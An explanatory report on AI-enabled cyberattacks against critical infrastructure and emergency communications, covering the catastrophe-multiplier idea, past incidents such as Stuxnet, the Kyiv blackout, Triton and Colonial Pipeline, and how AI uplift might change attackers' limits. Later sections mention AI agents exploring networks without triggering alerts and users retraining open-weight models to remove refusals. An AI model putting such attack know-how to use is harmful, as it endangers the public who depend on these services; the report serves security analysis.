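# AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and emergency communications, and how they worsen crises

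## What are critical infrastructure and emergency communications, and what is a catastrophe multiplier?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, fuel, health care and telecommunications, whose failure endangers lives or the economy. Emergency communications are the systems that carry calls for help, dispatch and connect responders, and warn the public. Both depend on computers, so attackers can disrupt them remotely. Artificial intelligence (AI) may let more people carry out attacks and let attackers do more damage. Losing emergency communications does the most harm when another crisis is already under way.

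On 29 June 2012, for example, a derecho, a long-lived band of thunderstorms with destructive straight-line winds, formed in Iowa and reached the Mid-Atlantic states within a day. It killed 22 people and cut power to more than 3.7 million customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, reported in *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013) that at least 77 call centres for 911, the US emergency number, lost some or all of their connections. Seventeen of them, in areas with more than two million residents, lost service completely. One centre, in Fairfax County, Virginia, estimated that it missed about 1,900 emergency calls. The FCC's subsequent rule proposal, *Improving 9-1-1 Reliability* (2013), added that eleven centres in West Virginia could not receive 911 calls for as long as twelve hours.

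No attack caused the 911 failure, and the investigators attributed much of it to avoidable faults in planning and equipment, notably backup power that did not work. Nobody knows how many people died because their calls went unanswered. Newspapers reported that one man died after fallen electrical wires struck him, while bystanders tried for more than half an hour to reach 911. But the large network failures came later, and the FCC's investigators did not think they had played a part in his case. Smaller outages of this kind still happen. Powell County, Kentucky, lost its 911 service after storms on 11 August 2026, according to LEX 18's *Powell County experiencing 911 outage after severe weather rolls through the region* (2026).

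### What makes infrastructure critical

A 2001 US statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems whose loss would badly weaken the country's security, its economy, or public health and safety. A presidential memorandum of April 2024, *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, opens with much the same wording. Because the definition is based on the effects of losing a system, systems of any size or ownership can qualify, including a private pipeline or a piece of software.

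The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, one of which is emergency services. Emergency services deal with the casualties when other sectors fail, but they depend on those same sectors to operate. A call centre cannot take calls without electricity or telephone lines, for example. Grzegorzewski and Holden (2023), in *911?*, observed that emergency services still attract much less attention and money than energy does. One reason is that trouble on one of the country's three power grids can affect far more people at once than trouble at one local call centre.

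### Office computers and industrial computers

An electricity or water company has an office network for email, billing and customer records. It also has operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. A billing fault delays invoices, but a fault in operational technology can stop a pump, cut power to a neighbourhood or damage a machine that takes months to replace.

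Much of this work is done by programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Many times a second, a controller reads its sensors, runs a stored program on the readings and sets its outputs. In a water tower, for example, it reads the water level, starts the pump when the level drops below a set mark and stops it at a higher one. Operators in a control room can monitor many controllers at once and change their settings remotely through a supervisory layer called SCADA, short for "supervisory control and data acquisition".

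Software makers fix security flaws by issuing patches. An office can install a patch overnight and restart its laptops, but restarting a controller at a waterworks can stop whatever it runs, so engineers tend to hold patches until planned maintenance. They also need to test each patch first. Some control systems need timing accurate to the millisecond, and security additions can slow them badly, as a US expert committee warned in 2003 in the National Academies' *Types of Threats Associated with Information Technology Infrastructure*. Controllers often stay in service for well over a decade, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. As a result, publicly known flaws can stay unpatched for years.

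Switching the equipment off is no easier. Staff can unplug an office computer that shows signs of an intruder and use another, but unplugging a controller may stop the water. Some plants can operate the valves by hand instead, if they still employ enough people who know how.

The control systems that the National Academies committee described had little or no built-in security, and many accepted commands without checking who had sent them. Manufacturers have since added such checks to many products, but equipment from that period can still be in use. Isolation used to provide some protection, since an intruder had to get into the building. Owners have given up part of that protection by connecting industrial devices to ordinary computer networks, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) finds that this change has increased exposure to attack.

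### The three channels of emergency communications

In an emergency, messages travel from the public to the authorities, among the authorities, and from the authorities back to the public. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses this division in its *Emergency Services Sector Cyber Risk Assessment* (2023), which is based on expert workshops held in 2011. Jones, Wells and Wolin used the same division earlier in *Cybersecurity and Urban Terrorism* (2006).

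The public reaches the authorities mainly by telephone. A call to 911 goes to the nearest available call centre, where a call taker works out where the caller is and what has happened, and in some areas explains what to do until help arrives. This channel can fail partially. During the derecho, some centres still received calls but lost the automatic display of the caller's location, which is important when the caller cannot give an address. Call centres also depend on commercial telephone networks that they do not control. Next Generation 911, the internet-based replacement for the older telephone network behind US emergency calls, lets operators reroute calls to centres far outside a damaged area, as the FCC noted. It also connects many more devices and databases to the system, and Grzegorzewski and Holden warned that each of them is a possible way in for attackers.

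Call centres use computer-aided dispatch software to record emergency calls, locate callers and assign responders, and they talk to crews by radio. Dispatchers can go back to pen and paper, but they work more slowly that way. Jones and colleagues thought the links between agencies were probably weaker than the links within each one. A fire department uses its own radio every day, but it relies heavily on its connection to the regional emergency centre only in a large crisis. Commanders at the scene can talk face to face, but they have difficulty when they need to call for more help from elsewhere.

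Authorities warn the public through sirens, broadcasts and messages to phones. A false message can do as much harm as no message at all. CISA's experts expected an inaccurate alert to send responders to the wrong place, frighten people and make them slower to believe the next warning. Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) describe in *Over-reliant and underprepared* how false alerts can also overload the emergency line, because frightened people call to ask whether the danger is real. Jones and colleagues doubted that attackers could block all public warnings, because television, radio and other outlets give officials many ways to reach people.

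### Harm as a product

Disaster specialists commonly express risk as a product. The standard formula appears in PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk*, a United Nations reference page:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the damaging process or event, such as a windstorm. Exposure refers to the people, buildings and other assets in its path. Vulnerability refers to the conditions that make them more likely to suffer harm, such as a patient's reliance at home on an electric breathing machine. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) also uses these definitions for much larger disasters.

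The formula has no separate place for the ambulance. Official UN terminology makes room for it: the definition in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists capacity alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Its notes explain that some risk remains however well a society prepares, and that emergency services have to deal with what is left. An index for comparing countries goes a step further and puts a number on the missing factor. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, the formula becomes:

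Risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × vulnerability^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

The exponents turn the product into a geometric mean, so doubling one score raises the total by about 26 per cent. The scores rank countries and do not predict deaths. What carries over to a single disaster is the multiplication. If any factor is zero, so is the risk: a cyclone over empty land endangers nobody, and in theory a society with a perfect response would suffer no loss either. For one event, a simpler version is enough:

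Harm = hazard × exposure × vulnerability × failure of response

Let the last factor equal 1 when emergency services work normally. A catastrophe multiplier is something that increases the harm of another crisis, whether or not it would do much harm alone. Losing emergency communications does this by raising the last factor above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the emergency line raised deaths by half. The outage would cause one additional death in a county that would have had two emergency deaths on a quiet day, and 100 additional deaths in a disaster that would otherwise have killed 200 people.

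A failed response adds little to a disaster that kills nearly everyone at once, because help can save only those who are still alive when it could reach them. The factors in real disasters are also correlated. A storm that injures many people is likely to bring down telephone lines as well. CISA pointed out that a backup call centre is often close to the main one, so the same storm can hit both. Its experts rated natural disaster as the most likely of their scenarios for the loss of emergency communications.

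How long an outage lasts probably matters too. Connor and colleagues presented senior officials from US emergency agencies with a fictional attack on their technology during a terrorist incident. They concluded that agencies could manage a short outage but would probably struggle with a long one, or with one that coincided with a physical attack. They interviewed only eight people about what they expected to do, so the finding is more a reason for further research than a measurement of how agencies would cope.

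"Catastrophe" has a narrower meaning in some of this literature. Stauffer and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for events that could kill at least a tenth of humanity or alter its future course, and they estimate that COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1 per cent. The toll of the 2012 derecho was far below both figures. A multiplier can worsen a crisis of any size. Whether it could turn a local disaster into something much larger depends partly on cascades, in which the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Using a survey of specialists, Stauffer and colleagues picked out ten hazards, from 302 on a UN list, that might escalate worldwide, and infrastructure disruption was one of them. This selection rests only on expert opinion about events with few precedents.

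### Causing a crisis and worsening one

An attack is a catastrophe multiplier when it worsens a crisis that the attacker did not start, such as by blocking the emergency line during a flood. The kind of target does not determine whether an attack is a multiplier. Blacking out a city on a mild day causes a new crisis, but a blackout during a heatwave is a multiplier because it stops the air conditioning when the heat is already dangerous.

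The idea predates current AI. In 2003 the National Academies committee called an attack on computers a possible "amplifier" of a physical attack. The committee thought that if attackers disrupted civil communications without physical damage, service would probably return fairly soon. It expected the most catastrophic results when an attack on computers was part of a larger assault and false information or broken communications kept help from arriving. Jones and colleagues noted that the supporting attack might come before the main one or at the same time, so responders could be at a disadvantage from the start.

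Connor and colleagues cite 226 terrorist attacks on ambulance and fire crews since 1970, about 28 per cent of them secondary attacks on crews already responding to an earlier attack. These were physical attacks, such as bombings and assaults, so they are evidence that some groups want to cripple a response but little evidence of whether such groups could do it through a computer. Connor and colleagues also discuss sceptics who doubt it, arguing that terrorists mostly lack the skills, already have methods that work, and have carried out very few such cyberattacks despite decades of warnings.

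An attack can also become a catastrophe multiplier without anyone planning it. For example, a criminal might lock an emergency call centre's computers for ransom the day before a tornado hits. An attack that worsens a crisis can be much smaller than one that causes a crisis, because it doesn't have to do serious harm by itself. But it does have to coincide with a crisis, which the attacker might start, wait for or encounter by chance.

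### Quality and accessibility

AI could change both how much a skilled attacker can do (quality) and how many people can attack at all (accessibility). An expert with a capable AI system might find flaws faster, work on several targets at once or succeed against defences that would otherwise have held. Someone who lacks the knowledge to break into an industrial network might manage it with an AI system's help. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability an attacker gets from AI beyond what other tools and sources already give. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security, treats new kinds of attack and changes in the skill an attack requires as separate research questions.

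Expected harm is roughly the product of the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage each success does. Better AI tools raise the last three for people who were already dangerous. Wider access to those tools raises the number of attackers, but newcomers will usually be less able than experts, so doubling the number of attackers need not double the harm.

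Accessibility gets so much attention because AI could let groups other than states do serious damage. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), perhaps only states had the skill to physically destroy infrastructure through a cyberattack, and they had reason to hold back because the victim might treat it as an act of war. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) raises the possibility that terrorists with AI help would be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure, because they are harder to hold to account and fear retaliation less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case about "rogue actors". If these arguments are right, wider access removes the skill barrier for the people whom deterrence restrains least. However, they are arguments about what might happen, and they don't measure how much an AI system helps a novice attack a real plant.

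As of 2023, public records showed attacks on 911 only by individual hackers without the resources of a state, according to Grzegorzewski and Holden. Connor and colleagues, writing three years later, list criminals, pranksters and states among those who have attacked emergency services. Some of these attacks, such as a hoax call that sends armed police to a false emergency, need little more than a telephone. AI can do less to make such attacks easier, so more of any added danger would have to come from making them more effective, through more attacks at once, more convincing deception or better timing.

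The two effects can also lead to catastrophe in different ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) links a greater volume of attacks to accidental catastrophes, in which one of many intrusions does more damage than the attacker intended. It links deliberate catastrophes to terrorists gaining access to advanced tools. The paper also predicts that the same technology will make defenders more skilled, especially at the small and medium-sized organisations that run much of the critical infrastructure and cannot afford many experts of their own.

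## What have cyberattacks on infrastructure done, and why not more?

Attackers had used computers to break machines, black out part of a capital city and stop a major fuel pipeline before AI could help them much. None of the attacks described below caused a confirmed death. Most affected services returned within hours or days, and the most costly attack mainly damaged office computers.

### Attacks on industrial equipment

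Stuxnet was malware (malicious software) meant to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Many security experts suspect the United States and Israel of creating it, but neither government has acknowledged it. The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at supersonic speed. Stuxnet interfered with the programmable logic controllers that ran the centrifuges, so that they changed speed and broke while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked out from UN inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010.

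Experts disagree about how much this achieved. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges failed every year anyway, and Albright and colleagues could not rule out a manufacturing fault. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same winter, although it stayed far below the machines' intended output. Diplomats told Warrick, in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, that the plant's managers rushed to replace every broken machine so that inspectors would see no drop in output. Iran also halted enrichment briefly in November 2010, without giving a reason. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* reports that some Obama administration officials believed Stuxnet had delayed the nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Other assessments stress how quickly the plant recovered. The lost machines may have been hard to spare, since Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total,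 according to a later estimate quoted by the Iran Times.

The next attack had a more visible but shorter effect. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when most people in Kyiv were asleep, hackers shut down a transmission substation outside the city. Kyiv lost about one-fifth of the electricity it was using at the time, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database from a NATO-accredited research centre. Staff switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). They had all of it back in an hour and a quarter. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), attributes the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. He found that it did even less economic harm than Sandworm's attack a year earlier, which had cut power in western Ukraine for six hours.

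Sandworm wanted to do more than cut power for an hour. The industrial security company Dragos found that the attackers also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment from damage. Had this worked, it could have broken machinery that takes far longer to replace than it takes to close a switch and restore power. It failed because the attackers had misaddressed their commands.

The cyberattack that came closest to killing people may be the one on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, though it caused only a shutdown. Attackers put malware, now known as Triton, into the plant's safety controllers, separate computers that halt a process when it becomes unsafe. Without these controllers, a fault can end in a gas release and an explosion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous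 Malware*. On 4 August 2017 the altered code failed an internal check, so the controllers safely shut down part of the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022).

Engineers spent more than a week cleaning the infected systems and restarting the plant. E&E News judged this a small setback for a company with annual sales of over $9 billion. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* reports that the controllers' manufacturer did not recognise an earlier shutdown, in June, as an attack. The attackers therefore stayed in the network for another two months and infected six safety controllers. It is unclear whether they meant to cause an explosion.

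### Attacks on office computers

NotPetya spread much further than any of these because it attacked ordinary office computers. Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program and activated it on 27 June 2017. It copied itself from machine to machine and destroyed their data. It also displayed a fake ransom demand, but no key for recovering the files existed, so victims had to rebuild their systems or restore them from backups.

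One expert who helped with the clean-up told Maschmeyer that about 500,000 computers in Ukraine had stopped working. The malware reached organisations in 65 countries, including a Russian state oil company, and cut Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by around 0.5 per cent. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, estimates the total damage at more than $10 billion and says the attack disrupted the shipping company Maersk for a week.

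The Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the US East Coast, stopped in May 2021 after a criminal gang attacked its owner with ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang had reached the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline on 7 May to keep the malware away from the control systems. The gang therefore interrupted a region's fuel supply without needing to know anything about pumps or valves. Panic buying emptied many petrol stations in the south-eastern states before the company restarted the pipeline on 12 May. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, as BlueDot Impact notes, and the US Justice Department later recovered about half of it.

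### Access without disruption

Other intruders gain hidden access to a system and keep it for possible later disruption, which is called pre-positioning. In February 2024 CISA and other US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt operational technology during a major crisis or a war with the United States. No known disruption followed, and so far the organisations have only had to find and remove the intruders.

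Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that attackers can get into infrastructure companies' networks, so a lack of access probably doesn't explain why infrastructure has been safe. It is weaker evidence that they could have done lasting damage, because an intruder in a water company's email system still has to reach the pump controls and work out how to misuse them.

### Why the damage was limited

To damage a machine, an attacker needs to understand the physical process as well as the software, whereas a hacker can delete an office computer's files without knowing what is in them. Stuxnet's creators knew how the centrifuges at Natanz worked and how the plant connected them. Albright and colleagues pointed out that, if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's creators also knew things about its equipment that UN inspectors did not. This knowledge is hard to reuse. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of computers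 on three continents but was harmless to most of them, because it acted only where it found the equipment it was designed for. Maschmeyer quotes a similar judgement by Dragos that damaging many sites with the method used in Kyiv would be very difficult.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyberattacks give strong countries a small advantage over weak ones, because the weapons are complex to build and strong countries can afford the specialists. Many people had expected cyberattacks to help the weak. Lindsay argued that this complexity also makes defence more feasible than people think.

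Attackers also struggle to test their work. Few can build a copy of a refinery or a power grid, and a trial on the real one may expose them. Both the Kyiv and Triton attacks failed because of errors that a realistic rehearsal might have caught. Sandworm could test more easily for NotPetya, because office networks resemble each other. Earlier in 2017 it had tested its method of spreading malware on two financial institutions, then released a smaller attack that hit 134 victims. Even so, it seems to have underestimated how far NotPetya would spread.

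When an attack works, operators can often work around it. In Kyiv they switched to manual control. At Natanz the centrifuges broke so often that the plant already had spares and was designed for quick replacements. A newer, more automated plant may be harder to run by hand. Manual control would also have helped much less in Kyiv if the attempted attack on the protective devices had succeeded and equipment had been damaged.

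Attackers also have reasons to hold back. States that attack infrastructure risk retaliation. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, says in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond to such an attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well. Using a method also tends to make it less effective later, since other potential victims can then fix the flaw. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects even a very large attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using the best tools on everything at once makes little sense.

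Criminals hold back because they need victims who can pay, and because a disaster brings police and intelligence agencies after them. The gang behind the Colonial Pipeline shutdown said publicly afterward that it wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society. That restraint is unreliable, though, because the gang's attack had already stopped the pipeline.

### The subversive trilemma

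Maschmeyer tries to explain the modest results with a single theory. Hackers work like spies, he argues. They secretly enter a system that someone else built and turn it against its owner, which is what he means by subversion. This is cheaper and less risky than open force, but it depends on secrecy and on machinery that the attacker only partly understands. The result is a trade-off among three things:

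- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's command of the system and of the effects produced through it.

Improving an attack's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and settle for easier targets. A more intense effect requires deeper access or access to more systems, and either makes discovery more likely. Careful attackers can reduce these risks, but that takes time, and they may have to limit the damage to avoid hitting the wrong victims. According to Maschmeyer, at most two of the three can be high at once. Stuxnet combined intensity with control but took five years to develop.

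The Kyiv attack fits the theory well. Maschmeyer calculates that Sandworm spent 31 months on it, twelve more than on the previous year's blackout, and used the time to build a more destructive weapon. Yet this more ambitious attack failed, and the outage was shorter. The 31 months run from May 2014, when the group began its campaign against Ukrainian power companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* dates the break-in at the Kyiv utility itself to early 2016, less than a year before the blackout. Defenders still had plenty of chances to detect it. The laboratory counted 548 possible signs of the intrusion before the blackout and judged that 353 of them were relatively likely to be noticed.

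NotPetya is hard to reconcile with Maschmeyer's theory because it was both fast and intense. It took six months to develop and had the largest effect of the five Russian operations he studied. Maschmeyer replies that Sandworm gave up control to achieve this. The malware spread into Russia, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers. In October 2017 Sandworm released a successor that used much of the same code but spread less freely and could be reversed. It took twelve months to develop and hit about 200 targets. The comparison supports Maschmeyer, since the group gained control but lost speed and scale.

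But NotPetya still did enormous harm, and an attacker who doesn't mind hitting bystanders loses little when malware spreads too far. Maschmeyer asked whether cyber operations help a state reach its political goals, not how much damage they can do. His measure of control also makes the theory easier to confirm. It counts failure to produce the intended effect as a sign of poor control, so any ambitious attack that fails will seem to fit. The evidence is also narrow, since all five operations he studied came from the same side of a single conflict.

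Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts the trade-off between speed, intensity and control but thinks it applies to much more than subversion. Bomber crews in the Second World War faced it too, and bombing was still effective. Healey adds secrecy as a fourth quantity, because attackers can choose how much of it they need. His main objection concerns attacks that reach thousands of organisations through one shared weakness. He finds it unsurprising that Maschmeyer's most successful examples, NotPetya and the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, were both of this type. He also objects that Maschmeyer set ransomware aside in a footnote as unimportant to competition between states, even though the Colonial shutdown clearly affected national security.

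### Attackers who want casualties

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Healey argues that cyber operations have looked weak partly because states were unwilling to take bigger risks, and that a government afraid of collapse might take them. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answers that cyber operations work less well the more important and urgent the goal is, because the attacker still has to exploit the target in secret.

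Healey was writing about states, but his argument applies with more force to a terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible. The record contains hardly any attempts by such a group to do this through infrastructure. If each attempt to cause mass casualties had a 45 per cent chance of success, five attempts in a row would still all fail about one time in twenty. The five attacks in this section are weaker evidence than five such failures would be, because, with the possible exception of Triton, the attackers do not seem to have been trying to kill anyone.

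Some of the limits would still hold, however. A terrorist may not care where malware spreads or whom it hurts, and so can do without the control over its spread that Sandworm lost with NotPetya. Control of the machinery is harder to do without. The mistakes in Kyiv and at Petro Rabigh would also have stopped attackers who wanted to kill people. The lack of mass casualties is therefore decent evidence that physical destruction is technically hard, but poor evidence about what would happen if people who wanted it acquired the skill.

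### The limits on attackers

An attacker who wanted to do serious and lasting damage to infrastructure has had to deal with seven limits:

1. Large operations need skilled people, who have often worked on them for months or years.
2. Attackers have to understand the physical process and the particular equipment they want to disrupt.
3. They can rarely test an attack on a realistic copy of the target.
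4. They have to stay hidden while they prepare, and discovery can end the operation.
5. Attacks on industrial equipment are hard to repeat at many sites because the sites differ, and malware that spreads by itself is hard to control.
6. Operators can limit the damage with manual control, independent safety systems, spare parts and backups.
7. The most capable attackers have had reasons to hold back, because states fear retaliation and criminals want to be paid.

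## How could AI make these attacks better and easier?

AI weakens some of the seven limits on attackers much more than others. It can supply skill and specialist knowledge, speed up preparation and let one group work on many targets at once. It helps less with rehearsing an attack on machinery or finding out whether the attack worked, and it can't stop an operator from closing a valve by hand.

### Skill and specialist knowledge

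Stuxnet's creators had to understand centrifuges as well as software. To acquire such knowledge, attackers might once have had to obtain the equipment itself or study its manuals at length, according to Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The effort often discouraged hackers, according to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026).

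Attackers who don't understand industrial systems can now ask an AI model about them. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report from CBINEWS, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that obscurity used to protect these systems because only a few experts understood them. He expects groups one level below the best state hackers to gain abilities that only those hackers had.

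Much of the information a model can give about pumps and controllers comes from published material, so a determined attacker could find it anyway. The model saves the attacker the work of finding the right passage, understanding it and applying it to the case at hand.

Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get, because no manual describes how its engineers connected the tanks or which alarms they have switched off. Intruders have to learn this from the plant's drawings, maintenance records and emails, and they may steal far more documents than they have time to read. An AI model can search thousands of pages in an afternoon. This could help a group like Volt Typhoon, which spent years inside infrastructure companies' office networks.

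Both the model's answers and the engineering drawings can be wrong, and an attacker who knows no engineering may not notice. A model might catch a mistake like Sandworm's misaddressed commands in Kyiv, but it might also introduce a new one.

### From a published flaw to a working attack

When a software maker issues a patch, it also reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Turning that information into an attack used to take skilled work, which gave owners time to install the patch. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026), a summary of studies released around a large security conference, reports that attackers are exploiting flaws faster and defenders have less time to respond.

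AI can also find flaws that nobody has published. An automated system run by the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 3,915 open-source software projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4 per cent of them previously unreported, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). A criminal group with a similar system would keep its findings secret rather than report them to the people who maintain the software, as a security company can.

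Faster attacks probably matter less for industrial controllers than for office computers. Owners often leave known flaws in controllers for years, so even slow attackers have time to exploit them. Staff can patch office networks within days, so attacking a few days sooner can decide whether an intruder gets in. Attackers often enter a plant through its office network, so speed still matters for the plant.

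### Hiding, adapting and rehearsing

A person exploring a network they have broken into has to choose between working fast and staying hidden. An AI agent, a program in which a model takes a series of actions by itself, can work slowly for weeks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, as saying "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver of Armadin, another security firm, says that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts.

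Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Agents also don't always escape notice. In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was testing made so many requests that they knocked out one of the company's own systems.

Agents can also adapt. Ordinary malware follows its author's instructions, so an unexpected obstacle may stop it, but an agent can read the error message and try something else. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents did this in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

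In a working plant, trial and error is risky for the attacker, because each failed attempt may raise an alarm or make a safety system shut the process down. It is also risky for the public. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, as Sabin points out, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. A clumsy attacker with a persistent agent could therefore cause disruption without gaining control of anything.

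AI may also help attackers build a simulation of a plant to rehearse on. But the simulation can only be as accurate as their information about the plant, and they would have trouble finding out what the simulation was missing.

### Many sites at once

Stuxnet did nothing on most of the computers it reached because it was designed to attack a specific equipment setup. AI agents could adapt an attack to each site they entered, so differences between plants would offer less protection.

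Those differences may be shrinking anyway. Robert M. Lee, who founded Dragos, argued this in a talk summarised by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He said that for decades a chemical plant in Saudi Arabia had nothing in common with a waterworks in Pennsylvania, so attackers struggled to repeat an attack elsewhere and serious attacks were rare. Lee thinks industry has moved away from this variety for good reasons, such as efficiency.

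AI could also make smaller targets worth attacking. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort before. That could change as attackers automate more of the work. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by the large AI companies.

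### What AI does not provide

A remote attacker sees a plant through its sensors, which measure only what the engineers chose to measure. A reading of zero flow might mean that a pump has broken, someone has closed a valve or the sensor has failed. Stuxnet's creators presumably faced a version of this problem. AI can interpret readings faster, but it can't supply measurements that the sensors don't take.

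Separated networks also remain an obstacle, because an AI agent in the office network can't reach the pump controls if the two aren't connected, however fast it works. But many plants do have some connection, perhaps for remote maintenance, so the separation is often weaker than it looks on a diagram. Manual controls and spare parts still help after an attack succeeds.

An attack usually also requires someone who wants to carry it out. A state may hold back to avoid war, and a criminal gang may hold back because a business it destroys can't pay a ransom. Better tools don't change those motives, but they make attacks easier for people who already want to cause harm and have no such reasons to hold back.

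### More attackers or better attackers

A simple formula shows how accessibility and quality affect the number of attacks that work:

Expected successes = groups × attempts per group × chance of success

As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each make five attempts, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 5 × 2% = 2. With ten times as many groups, it would be 20. If the original 20 groups doubled their chance of success instead, it would be 4.

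A tenfold rise in the chance of success would also give 20, so the formula itself does not favour accessibility. But the number of groups may have more room to grow than the chance of success. The people who would attack infrastructure if they could may far outnumber those who are able to now, while the best groups may already be fairly close to the highest success rate possible against a hard target.

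However, if the 180 new groups were less competent and succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of their attempts, they would add 1.8 successes, for a total of 3.8, slightly less than the result of doubling the original groups' chance of success. AI could also raise the number of attempts each group makes, because a group that pays for an agent's time can make more than one that relies on its own staff.

Counting successes also gives a brief drop in a town's water pressure the same weight as the destruction of a region's transformers. The worst outcomes probably need several difficult steps in a row, which makes quality more important. If an attack has five steps that all have to work, a group with a 50 per cent chance at each step would complete it about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raised that chance to 80 per cent, the group would complete it about 33 per cent of the time. A newcomer with a 10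 per cent chance at each step would complete it once in 100,000 attempts, so even thousands of newcomers would add very little.

Under these assumptions, wider access to AI would mostly cause more small disruptions, while better tools for capable groups would cause more catastrophes. This holds only if the results still depend on the attacker's own skill. If an AI system could carry out all five steps by itself, everyone with access to it could attack with the same skill, so wider access would also cause more catastrophes.

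### Measuring uplift

An attacker's use of AI doesn't show that the attack depended on it, because attackers already have manuals, search engines, ready-made hacking software and other criminals they can hire.

Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on how one measures uplift. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent and an expert's from 40 to 50 per cent. The novice's chance triples, while the expert's rises by only a quarter. But over 100 attempts each, the expert would gain ten successes on average and the novice two.

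Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the kind of threat the user posed, how much the company's model Claude had contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The share of users with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

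This fits the idea that AI helps people who lack skill, but it doesn't measure uplift directly, because nobody knows what these users would have managed without Claude. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They designed the score to show which cases deserve attention, and say it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

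Most of the users seemed to want help with preparation. About 69 per cent used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Accounts that used it to move through a network had higher risk scores on average. An experiment could measure uplift better by giving similar people the same task, some with AI and some with only older tools. Meserole called for more studies of this kind.

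### Open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts, as Anthropic did. A developer loses these options when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and the developer can't take it back. Large models need expensive computers, but attackers can rent or steal access to them.

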